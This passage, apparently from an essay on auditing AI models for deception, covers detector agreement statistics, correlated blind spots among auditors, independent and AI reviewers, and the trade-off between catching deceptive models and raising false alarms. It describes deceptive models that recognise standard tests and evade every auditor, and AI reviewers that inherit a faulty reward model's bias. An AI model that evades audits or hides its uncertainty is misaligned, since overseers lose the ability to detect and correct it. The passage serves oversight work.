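κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Chance agreement for this detector is also 90%, because it always answers "honest" and people answer "honest" 90% of the time. Its kappa is therefore 0, while a detector that matched every human label would score 1. Researchers should also report misses and false alarms separately, since two detectors with the same kappa can make different mistakes.

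High agreement between a detector and human labels shows only that the detector judges as people do. If a lie is subtle enough to fool the people who label the transcripts, the detector will learn to label it honest and still score well. Transcripts from planted models help, because the researchers know at least what they trained those models to do. A detector can also stop working when a new model writes differently, so a company would have to repeat the check for each major release.

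### Three auditors who make the same mistake

The obvious way to depend less on one person is to ask several. Suppose each of three auditors misses 40% of deceptive models. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given model is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

Now suppose that 30% of deceptive models fool everyone who uses the usual methods, perhaps because these models recognise the usual tests. Each auditor misses one in seven of the other 70%. Each still misses 40% overall, since 30% + 70%/7 = 40%, so their individual records look exactly the same as before. But the chance that all three miss a model is

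0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ ≈ 30.2%.

Adding a hundred more auditors of the same kind would never bring the joint miss rate below 30%, but adding one with a different method could. Suppose she also misses 40% of deceptive models, but her misses are independent of theirs. She and one of the original auditors would together miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, much less than any number of auditors using the same method.

A company can tell whether its auditors make independent mistakes or share blind spots only by comparing which planted models each one misses. Suppose two auditors each miss 40 of 100 deceptive models. If their mistakes are independent, they should have about 16 misses in common. If 30 of the models fool every auditor and the remaining mistakes are independent, they should have about 31 in common. Their individual scores are the same in both cases.

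A company that can afford another auditor should ask what she would do or know that its current auditors don't. One auditor might study the training data, another the activations, and a third the model's behaviour in long tasks. They should work separately at first, because if someone proposes a theory at an opening meeting, they may all spend the next week testing it.

### Outside auditors and AI reviewers

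An outside audit helps most when the auditor brings something the developer's team lacks, such as different tests, different expectations or no stake in the release. It helps much less if she runs the developer's own tests and reads its draft conclusions first. She would then be like the second firearms examiner, and the developer's higher standing or better knowledge of the model might make her even more likely to agree. Even an independent auditor will probably miss the same models if her access only lets her use the methods that already failed.

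A company could ask outsiders to record their verdict before they see the internal one, and then publish both. If the two differ, someone has to find out why, and the reason may reveal more about the model than either verdict.

AI reviewers can read every transcript without getting tired, and they can apply every time a rule such as considering the opposite. They can also judge the same transcript many times under different model names. If a reviewer's verdict changes with the developer's name, the company can measure that bias in an afternoon instead of the months it would take with people.

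But an AI reviewer may share the faults of the model it reviews, especially if the same company trained both. Suppose the company trains the model and its reviewer with a faulty reward model that gives high scores to answers that hide uncertainty. The model learns to hide its uncertainty, and the reviewer learns that such answers are good. The reviewer would then approve the behaviour it should report, without intending to deceive. Copies of the same AI reviewer are an extreme case of auditors who make the same mistake, so adding more of them would hardly help.

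Using a model from another developer should reduce this risk but may not remove it, since companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. Planted cases can show how much two AI reviewers' mistakes overlap, as they can with human reviewers.

People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI reviewer passed, because reading only the flagged ones can uncover its false alarms but not the deception it missed. If 1% of the passed transcripts contain deception that a person would recognise, someone who reads 300 of them has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

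### More false alarms

With several reviewers, a company needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Take the earlier example of 1,000 models of which 10 are deceptive, and suppose that each auditor misses 40% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the possible rules give these results on average:

| The company holds back a model if | Deceptive models caught, of 10 | Harmless models held back, of 990 |
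|---|---|---|
| The only auditor flags it | 6.0 | 99 |
| Any of three auditors flags it | 9.4 | 268 |
| At least two of three flag it | 6.5 | 28 |
| All three flag it | 2.2 | 1 |

The rule that catches the most deceptive models also holds back more than a quarter of the harmless ones. If 30% of deceptive models fool every auditor, the rule catches only about 7 of 10, and there may be just as many false alarms. A majority vote produces far fewer false alarms but catches hardly more deceptive models than one auditor would.

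False alarms do harm besides delaying a release. If most flags turn out to be mistakes, managers will start to dismiss them, and an auditor who expects to be ignored may stop reporting her doubts. But a company can respond to a single flag by running a further test that uses a different method, and hold the model back only until that test is finished, rather than cancel the release.
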